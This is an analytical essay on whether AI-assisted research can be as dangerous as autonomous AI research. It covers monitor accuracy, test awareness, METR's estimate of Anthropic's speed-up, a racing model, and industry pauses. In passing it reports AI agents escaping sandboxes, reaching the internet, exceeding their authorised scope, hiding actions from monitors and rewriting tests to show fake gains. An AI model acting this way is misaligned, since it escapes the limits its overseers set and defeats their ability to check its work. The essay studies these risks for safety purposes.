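Having people read only one flag in 2,000 might not be negligent. Most flags could be trivial, and a further round of automated sorting could have picked out the 50 worst cases for people to read. Without the monitor, people would have had no practical way to search the work of 30,000 agents. But if one flag in a hundred pointed to real misconduct, there would be 1,000 real cases, and people would see at most 50 of them even if the sorting were perfect. AI systems would decide what happened to the other 950.

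How good AI is at this job therefore matters a lot. According to ai-monitor, the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, check another model's behaviour for known violations. Astra missed 19% of them, but 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning.

This is surprising, because Chan and colleagues count written reasoning among the things that make AI's work easier to check than a person's. Perhaps the monitoring model adopts the point of view it reads, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did when it analysed the Hugging Face transcripts for Wijk and colleagues. A monitor that didn't see the reasoning did better in the institute's test, but hiding the reasoning also removes evidence that might reveal an agent's intentions. New models also increasingly solve complex tasks without visible intermediate steps, according to ai-monitor, so there may be less reasoning to read in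 future.

Tests that people run before they approve a model have a similar weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of the institute's runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but someone who approves a model because it did well on such tests can't be sure that it will behave the same way in ordinary use, however carefully she reads the scores.

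None of this requires autonomous research. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes a division of labour in which AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. By the usual definitions, that is uplift or close to it. Yet a researcher who chooses every goal herself can still learn about the results mostly from AI systems, after other AI systems have checked them.

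The researcher's judgment is only as good as the information she receives. If an agent rewrites a test and the AI reviewer misses the change, she sees a six-point gain and sensibly decides to build on it.

A researcher who delegates checks to AI can still understand the checking process, even if she no longer reads most of the work. She could read a random sample of the transcripts that an AI monitor did not flag, or plant known faults and count how many it catches. This takes hours that a busy team may not want to spend, and it takes people who can recognise a fault.

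### What this does to the argument against autonomy

The argument that autonomous AI research is the greater danger assumes that human researchers still use their own judgment when AI helps them. The evidence supports a weaker premise, that AI help for human researchers is safer to the degree that they understand the work.

Lin and colleagues (2026), whose proposal Bodkin and colleagues discuss, think oversight becomes empty when people's understanding falls below a "cognitive integrity threshold". They would look for this threshold by regularly testing what people understand without AI help. A company probably wouldn't cross it all at once. Its researchers might understand their graders very well, their training code fairly well and their synthetic data hardly at all. A flaw in the data could then reach the next model, however well they understood the rest.

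Because of this unevenness, people don't have to read everything. A company that kept its best reviewers on training data and graders could hand much of its other code to AI at little risk. But the unevenness also makes the amount of work AI does a poor guide to how well people are protected. A company at the "leads" level on Epoch AI's scale, whose staff can explain each result they accept, may be safer than one at the "collaborates" level, whose staff direct the work closely but only skim the results.

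Even thin oversight is probably better than none. Researchers who have stopped reading the code can still halt an experiment, and a bad enough surprise might make them start reading again. Fully autonomous research wouldn't have people in a position to do this. When AI helps human researchers, how long they remain able to step in depends on how quickly people lose the relevant skills or fail to acquire them. The experiments on learning give some reason to think that new researchers will be less able to do so than the people who trained them.

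The human check can therefore fail even while people still choose the goals and sign off on every model. The autonomy ratings could stay the same if this happened, because they record only who does the work and who approves it.

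## How far AI has sped up research that people still direct

The autonomy ratings don't measure speed either. If people use the same kind of help more often, or the help gets better, a company's models could improve twice as fast while its ratings stay the same. The best public evidence on whether this has happened is METR's study of Anthropic.

### What METR examined

METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. They also interviewed about 15 employees, though the agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

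METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most METR staff on the project came to accept the twofold estimate, but they disagreed among themselves and remained very unsure.

A task is well specified if a program or a language model can grade it, as Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. One example is fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes. METR is less sure that progress has sped up on tasks that are not well specified, such as deciding which research project deserves a company's computing power.

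### From test scores to a multiplier

An acceleration multiplier measures how many times faster AI is progressing than in a stated earlier period. To estimate one, researchers need a score that can compare models from several different years. A single test rarely works because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it, so researchers combine many tests into an index.

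In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI describes how it built such an index for mathematics. It assumes that the chance of model i answering question j correctly is:

σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))

Here θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ turns the result into the probability that the model answers correctly, which is 50% when its ability equals the question's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they took different tests.

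The next step is to plot the scores against time and compare the slopes of the earlier and later trends. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 19, the multiplier is 1.9. This result depends as much on the old models' scores as on the new ones'. If the earlier rate was really 12 points a year, the multiplier is only 1.6, and if it was 8, the multiplier is 2.4.

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR measured progress by scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

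That interval doesn't cover every reasonable way of doing the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The drop to 1.4 could mean that other companies have sped up less, or that looking at Anthropic alone exaggerates the change.

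METR gives reasons for doubt in both directions. The index focuses on easily checked tasks, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. But some growth rates have risen further recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are in practice.

The concern about easily checked tasks is serious. One study in METR's *Notes* found that AI agents' code passed the automatic tests in a standard programming benchmark, but the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of it. A model can therefore improve quickly on such tests without becoming useful to researchers at the same rate. Still, much of AI research consists of writing code and raising scores, so a gain limited to checkable tasks could matter more there than in most other fields.

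### How much of the change AI caused

Comparing two trend lines can show that progress has sped up, but not why. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. That acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Scores for those models rose roughly two to three times as fast as scores for other models. Evidently, a change in how companies train models can also speed up progress.

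Epoch AI dates that change to 2024, so METR's baseline period already includes much of it. The arrival of reasoning models alone can't explain why Anthropic's progress sped up again after October 2025, although later improvements in the same kind of training might have contributed.

METR tentatively estimates that AI use in research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% figure is a judgment based on several kinds of evidence, and no experiment compared Anthropic with an otherwise identical company without AI.

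The 80% applies to the acceleration, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9 times the old pace, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI use alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The table repeats this calculation for other total speedups and other shares attributed to AI.

| Total pace, compared with the baseline | Pace from AI use alone, if it caused 60% of the gain | If it caused 80% | If it caused all of it |
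|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

At METR's central figures, then, progress has about doubled, but AI use alone hasn't quite doubled it.

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, that is twice the gain they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company.

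A twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubling for the company. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast (Amdahl's law). The employees may also be overestimating their gains. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers about the AI tools of early 2026, the median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR's *Featured Research* advises scepticism about even that.

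### Evidence that the public can't see

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's full report, which is about 100 pages long. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and help other developers go faster too. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

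His reason is fair, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could worsen the problem METR was studying. But it doesn't make the evidence easier to assess. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

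There are some reasons to trust METR's judgment anyway. It takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. The result also surprised its team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, so METR's staff don't seem to have set out to find a doubling. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz.

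### Whether computing power explains it

Some critics think Anthropic's spending on chips is a simpler explanation. Ball reports that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind and David Holtz of OpenAI were both sceptical of METR's results. According to Ball, the doubters' objections included the lack of published data and the even faster growth of Anthropic's spending on computing power.

METR has a good reply to the idea that training compute explains why progress was faster after October 2025. If a company multiplied its training compute by four every year, both before and after that date, this growth might produce much of its progress in both periods, but it couldn't explain why progress was faster in the second. Training compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

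Ball replies that companies need chips to run finished models as well as to train them. Every leading developer has greatly increased the computing power it uses to run models since METR's baseline period. At Anthropic, this computing power supports AI work on software engineering, experiment design, synthetic data and analysis.

Ball's point is good, and it is compatible with METR's explanation. If Anthropic buys more chips to run more copies of Claude, and those copies help its researchers work faster, AI use has still caused the speed-up. Ball has described what that help costs, which matters for the future because a gain that depends on ever more spending may fade when the spending stops growing, whereas a gain from better models could continue on the same chips. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible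 bottlenecks several times during the study and isn't confident in that finding.

### Who specifies the tasks

Ball also asks who specifies the "well-specified tasks" on which Claude is improving. He suspects human researchers usually do, following goals that managers set, so he finds little in the study beyond weak recursion.

He slightly misreads the phrase, which METR uses for the tests that measure progress. A task can have a clear test no matter who thought of it. An AI system that chose all of its own research projects could still be scored on programming problems written by people.

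But METR's interviews support Ball's conclusion. Employees told METR that AI speeds up the research mainly by assisting people. McCandlish summarized the study as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. These accounts come from people at the company, and METR had to judge them alongside internal documents that the public can't read. The accounts also agree with Anthropic's ratings for August, which listed no area of its research as fully autonomous.

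### Why Anthropic's account changed

Anthropic's public statements about AI speeding up its research grew stronger within three months. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September it still reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. According to Mowshowitz, that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that accompanies a new model, gives an estimate of at least 1.5 times as fast.

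A few days before METR published its study, Anthropic amended the filing for its planned stock-market listing. According to Ball, Anthropic wrote in the filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

The underlying estimates moved less than these statements suggest. METR read a private version of the August report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was already just below a twofold acceleration. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports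 that METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

New models also strengthened the evidence. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. It had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because METR included data from new, unreleased Anthropic models. A couple of unusually good models can steepen a trend for a few months, so each further model that fits the steeper trend is evidence that the change is more likely to last.

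The estimated speedup also depends on the baseline. METR compares Anthropic's present pace with its pace before October 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI. The August report compares research with AI to research without it. Suppose AI had already made research 20% faster in METR's baseline period and has since raised the pace by a factor of 1.7. Research would then be about twice as fast as it would be without AI, so the pace would have doubled by the August report's comparison but not by METR's.

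This may be why informed readers disagree about the filing. Based on her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already met its definition. The filing's wording, "may imminently meet", is more cautious, but companies about to sell shares have legal reasons to warn investors of things that might happen, so we can't infer from it how likely Anthropic thought this was.

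### Fast research with people in charge

In OpenAI's September figures, each researcher directs about twelve times as much agent work as at the start of the year, which suggests that heavy use of AI isn't limited to Anthropic. OpenAI collected these figures itself, and they measure how much work its researchers delegate rather than how much sooner they reach a result. If ten agents try the same fix and nine fail, the work of all ten counts toward the total. So we can't derive an acceleration multiplier from these figures to compare with METR's.

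The Anthropic evidence shows that a large speed-up probably doesn't require autonomous research. Anthropic's researchers were still directing most of the work closely in August, and by October the company was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. Even if the true multiplier is 1.3, a company gains almost four months of extra progress a year while its people stay in charge.

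However, a faster pace isn't evidence that the people directing the research are losing control. METR measured how quickly the models improved and looked for the causes, so its multiplier would be the same whether Anthropic's reviewers caught every serious fault or hardly any. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though METR thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research.

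## How human teams with AI help could race into the same danger

A company whose research runs twice as fast can use the extra speed for safety or for capability. It can test each model for longer and still finish earlier than it used to, or it can keep testing to a minimum and start on the next model at once. If its rivals have equally good AI help, its choice will depend heavily on what it expects them to do.

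The counter-argument to the case against autonomy starts from the choice between using AI's extra speed for safety and using it for capability. Several companies are competing to build the most capable AI, and any that use the speed for safety fall behind those that use it for capability, so most of it goes to capability. New models arrive more often, which leaves less time to test each one. They are also more powerful, so a fault that testers miss can do more harm. Eventually a company trains or releases a system it can't control. Its researchers may have read every result and warned of the danger, but its executives go ahead because they expect a rival to do the same a few weeks later.

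People direct the research throughout this scenario. OpenAI stressed in September that its people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems" (Fortune, 2026). But competition affects those decisions most, so a company can keep people in charge of them and still decide badly.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses this pressure mathematically. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

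Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures how much teams mind losing. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

If every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's level of safety is the smaller of 1 and Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team.

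For example, suppose the lead is 0.1 and e = 0.5. If the leader took every precaution, the second team could overtake it by lowering its own safety to just under 0.9. That would give it almost a 90% chance of success, worth almost 0.9, whereas letting the leader win is worth only 0.5. So the second team cuts its precautions, the leader cuts its own to stay ahead, and both continue until the leader's safety has fallen to 0.2. The second team stops there because overtaking the leader would require safety below 0.1, which would make its own success worth slightly less than 0.1. Staying behind is worth 0.1, since it values the leader's 20% chance of success at half.

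The leader wins, but with an 80% risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.3, its safety would be 0.6 and the risk 40%. Once its lead reaches 0.5, it can choose complete safety and still win.

Both teams would be better off if they both took every precaution. With a lead of 0.1, the outcome is worth 0.2 to the leader and 0.1 to the second team. With full precautions, the leader would still have won, and the outcome would have been worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the second team. But the second team would gain by breaking an agreement to take those precautions, and the leader knows this.

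Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk over all possible leads. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. The table shows what their formulas give for μ = 1 and e = 0.5.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
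| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. Reducing enmity between teams always helps, so the paper recommends building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

Surprisingly, teams in the racing model take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capability. This need not count against transparency, which almost all of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues favoured, because a company can publish its incidents and safety tests without telling its rivals how close it is to the next breakthrough. METR's study of Anthropic is riskier in this respect, since competitors learned from it that Anthropic's progress had probably doubled in speed.

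The racing model leaves out a lot. Its teams compete for a single prize, whereas companies release one AI system after another and can learn from mistakes that don't cause a disaster. The teams also know exactly how much risk they are taking, which no AI company does.

In the model, no AI does research autonomously, and all of the risk comes from the decisions of human teams. But the paper assumes that what they are building is dangerous, so it can't show that AI-assisted teams will build an uncontrollable system. It can only show why teams that are about to build one might go ahead.

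### How AI help changes the lead

The effect of AI help on this risk depends on which companies gain most from it. If lagging companies gain most, the lead shrinks and the race becomes more dangerous. In the example, shrinking the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 doubles the risk. If the leader gains most, it can take more precautions and still stay ahead.

In interviews by Field and colleagues, participants in 12 transcripts thought companies would keep their best research systems to themselves to preserve a competitive advantage. Participants in ten transcripts said that computing power is scarce and may be worth more inside the company than in a product. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do the work of researchers paid $1 million.

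But ten transcripts also mention financial pressure to release such systems. A startup founder pointed out that AI companies must raise another $20 billion every year, and investors want to see revenue grow. When a company sells access to its best model, its rivals' researchers can buy the same help, which shrinks the company's lead.

Even if AI sped up every company's research equally, it would shorten the time the leader has before others catch up. If the second company needs three months to catch up and everyone's research then doubles in speed, it needs only six weeks. The leader is just as far ahead in capability, but it has half as long to test its model before a rival catches up.

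A pause also sets a company back further when research moves faster. If a company works at twice its old pace, a six-week pause loses as much progress as a twelve-week pause would have before.

### Signs of racing in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises to have in place as its models improve. The new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

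That condition is close to the formula Δ/e, because it makes Anthropic's caution depend on how far ahead the company is. A reasonable defence is that if the most careful company stops while the others continue, a less careful one takes the lead, and the world may be no safer. But every company can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop when the race is close.

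Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described a similar conflict in September in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He wrote that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But he also wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it considers this "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He stressed that he didn't mean greatly accelerating such research was the right collective choice.

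Pachocki, who leads OpenAI's research, thinks companies should collectively be more careful, but OpenAI is pursuing the acceleration anyway to keep its competitive position. This is good evidence that competition shapes decisions even when the people making them understand the risk, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI has already trained a system it knew it couldn't control. Pachocki also promised that the company would unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary.

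Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep building more capable models quickly is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI built by others. For example, the models could help secure critical computer systems before attackers have equally good tools. Competition could then continue even among companies that care only about safety, since each would want better defences against what the others might build. He warned that this need must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

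In his lectures, Christiano estimated that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of AI systems taking over would be something like 50%. He called any such figure a subjective opinion, and he hopes the real risk is much lower because he doesn't expect people to take the very fastest route. His estimate supports the view that people's choices about speed matter a great deal. But it is weak evidence about the risk from uplift alone, because he also expects AI to automate much of AI research within the next year or two.

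### The companies that stopped

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly halted or delayed work on their most capable models.

| When | Company | What it halted or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned runs |
| August | Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
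| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |
| November | Anthropic | The main training run for its next flagship model | At least six weeks, until January |

The first of these pauses followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold after the two weeks ended. OpenAI later wrote that raising its security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

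These decisions count against the idea that competition leaves companies no choice, because people saw a problem and stopped valuable work even though stopping might have helped their rivals. The decisions also give some support to the original argument against autonomy, which assumes that people who can still judge the work will use that judgment cautiously. An AI system running the research might not have stopped itself, though people could still have shut it down from outside.

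However, OpenAI's stops are weaker evidence than they look, because they followed visible failures. The racing argument is most worrying when a company must decide, before anything has gone wrong, whether to delay because of a danger it only suspects.

Anthropic's November decision is a better test. The company postponed pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. Anthropic wanted more time to make the next model secure and bring it closer to human values. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that the company had moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, and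 was moving more than 100 other employees. Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Even so, the delay fits the racing model quite well. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026), a Romanian news report, says that only a few months often separate the leading American developers, and that Anthropic puts its lead over the big Chinese ones at six to twelve months. A company with a lead of a few months can spend six weeks on safety and probably stay in front. We would learn more from a company that paused long enough to fall behind.

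The delay isn't total either. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research would continue and make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News.

OpenAI's September pause raises the question of how much a company can fix in a short time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* describes how OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It said the tests had revealed no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a fairly modest assurance, because the agents had just found several difficult routes.

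Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that one of these could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The pause led to useful work, but outsiders had not confirmed that the work was sufficient.

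Cancelling a release doesn't stop development either. By the end of November, the AI Security Institute had already tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model in the same series. If the main danger comes from models that companies use internally, cancelling a public release removes only part of it.

Some observers suspect that these pauses hurt the companies less than they claim. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called a pause by competitors convenient for a company with billions in revenue, since that revenue would continue in the meantime. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports OpenAI's reply that its September pause did real harm to its competitive position. Both views are plausible, and nobody outside the companies can measure the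 harm, but it was small enough for two direct rivals to accept it several times within five months.

### What it would take to stop together

In the racing model, teams can avoid the bad outcome by agreeing to be careful, but only if each can trust the others to keep the agreement. The companies have discussed such an agreement a lot but so far haven't made one.

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation in August to a yellow flag in a Formula One race, when all drivers must slow down and nobody may overtake. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. A racing driver slows down because the rules require rivals to do the same, but an AI company that pauses voluntarily has no guarantee that its competitors will pause too.

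The phrase "pacing the frontier" was already in use by then. An open letter of that name called for a slower pace, and on 12 September Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman agreed almost immediately. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described this as a rare agreement among the major labs, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips the labs use, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down.

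*六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, explains that if competitors simply agreed to slow down together, the authorities might treat the agreement as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

Amodei now wants Congress to impose limits. In his second essay, of 30 November, he proposed an initial waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. A regulator could extend the period, and safety work would have limited exceptions. In the meantime, Anthropic will try a shorter wait itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to make future models more capable.

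Even if training were instant, a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow only four to six generations of models a year, compared with 26 for a wait of 14 days. Training already takes months, so neither wait would slow today's pace much on its own, but both would matter if AI cut training to a few days.

Lotz reports that Amodei presents the 14-day wait as a small first step towards a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei aims to prevent autonomy, but the rule as described applies however autonomously the model works, so it would slow uplift as well as autonomous research. For example, it would stop a researcher from using the new model as a coding assistant on capability research, even if she directed and checked everything herself.

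Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on the same day. They want a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with the limit rising as safety methods improve. Before moving to a higher level of capability, a company would have to show that it had reliable protection against the risks at that level. It would start by showing that people could see and understand what its models were doing.

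The two proposals differ most on enforcement. As UA.News notes, Amodei asks for government bodies and licensed auditors with the power to block dangerous models, while OpenAI doesn't specify the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Enforcement is essential in the racing model, because without it a leader that takes precautions could be overtaken by a second team that skips them.

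### Whether safety research can keep up

AI help can speed up safety research as well as capability research, so a faster race isn't necessarily more dangerous. Anthropic has been developing automated alignment researchers, AI systems that study how to make AI do what its developers intend. There are early signs that this can work. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment, published in April 2026, in which AI systems working autonomously found better solutions to one AI safety problem than human experts did.

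If better methods make precautions slow teams down less, companies have less reason to skip them. Suppose AI halves the speed a team loses with each precaution. In the racing model, a leader with a lead of 0.1 could then double its safety from 0.2 to 0.4, and the risk would fall from 80% to 60%. That is a large improvement, but the leader is still far from complete safety.

Capability research may benefit more from AI help than safety research does. Pachocki writes that current training methods tend to improve easily measured abilities faster than others. Benchmark scores give AI researchers a clear target, but nobody has a comparable score for whether a model would behave well in a situation its testers never imagined. One success on a well-defined safety problem doesn't tell us much about harder problems like this one.

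Safety research is also difficult to separate from capability research. Pachocki gives two examples of advances in alignment and monitoring that were closely tied to advances in capability. Training on human feedback made models safer and was also key to making them useful assistants. Monitoring a model's written reasoning became possible only after companies had built models that reason in writing. A company that sincerely works on safety can therefore still speed up the race.

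Some defences depend on steps that AI can't easily speed up. Chan and colleagues expect attackers and defenders in cybersecurity to move at similar speeds, since both work with software. In biology, they fear that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people must manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

Automated alignment researchers also bring back the worry about autonomy. They help most if they work without waiting for people, but then they are a form of autonomous AI research, on the subject where a hidden flaw might do the most damage. If people check all their results, the results are more trustworthy but arrive more slowly, and rivals who use AI for capability research may not wait. So this reply gives human teams a way to race more safely, but they get the full benefit only if they trust AI systems with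 the work that determines whether AI is trustworthy.

### Whether racing is dangerous mainly because it leads to autonomy

Defenders of the original argument can accept almost all the claims about racing and reply that racing does the most harm by making companies hand their research to AI. On this view, a company that is a few weeks behind removes its human reviewers to catch up, and what happens afterward causes the loss of control.

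The racing model makes this reply quite plausible, because removing reviewers is one way to trade safety for speed. This trade also becomes more tempting as AI improves, because faster AI systems spend more of each project waiting for people.

Suppose that improvements in AI triple the speed a team gains by dropping its precautions, while the leader's advantage over its rival stays the same. Relative to what the rival can gain by dropping precautions, that advantage falls from 0.3 to 0.1. With e = 0.5, the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 80%, although neither team has become more hostile or less skilled. The option of autonomous research can therefore make a race more dangerous even before anybody uses it, because each team has to consider that its rival might use it.

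This is a strong reason to worry about autonomous research, but racing could also be dangerous without it. Teams that had to keep human researchers could still shorten their tests, ignore warnings or train a much larger model than they knew how to monitor. If that model was capable enough to escape, it could do so without having done any AI research. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, weren't building a successor.

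How much a ban on autonomous research would help depends on how much time companies could save by removing people, compared with taking other shortcuts. AI still needs people for many research decisions, so a company that removed them might slow down. Companies are probably more tempted to reduce testing and weaken security. If AI becomes able to make these research decisions well, removing people will save far more time, and a ban would help more.

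### When AI obeys a small group

Racing could also end with very few people in firm control of AI. Pachocki warns of "extreme concentration of power" when a few people with a large computer can do what used to take thousands of experts. Chan and colleagues describe several ways this might happen. A state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. People with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key officials. Rulers who had automated much of the government would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

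This would be a grave harm, and some people may fear it more than AI that escapes control, but it is a different harm. If a general uses AI to stage a coup, the AI does what he wants, and its alignment with him is part of the problem. Better oversight by the general wouldn't help, because he is the person society needs protection from. Chan and colleagues also treat the erosion of checks on power and the loss of control over AI as separate risks. Evidence that human teams might use AI to seize power therefore doesn't show that they are likely to lose control of the AI.

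The two risks can call for opposite remedies. In the racing model, a large lead lets the leading team be careful, but it also threatens the balance of power because nobody else can stop the leader. Chan and colleagues suggest that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power, but it would also narrow the leads that allow companies to take precautions. Merging rival projects, one remedy Armstrong and colleagues propose, would reduce the number of racers but leave more power with whoever ran the merged project.

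The harms can also make each other worse. Chan and colleagues warn that a state that feared a rival's decisive lead might threaten or take preemptive action. In the racing model, that state has a high e, and both sides would then accept more risk to avoid losing.

Autonomous research could also make it easier to seize power. If AI only helped human researchers, a leader who wanted to use his company's AI against the public would still need many researchers to build and run it, and some might refuse, resign or warn others. If AI systems did all the research, he could proceed without those researchers.

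## What the argument means for setting capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability or effect at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards. For AI research, a company could tighten its safeguards once AI systems can do the research without people (an autonomy trigger) or once research speeds up by a certain amount (an acceleration trigger). It could also use both and act on whichever comes first.

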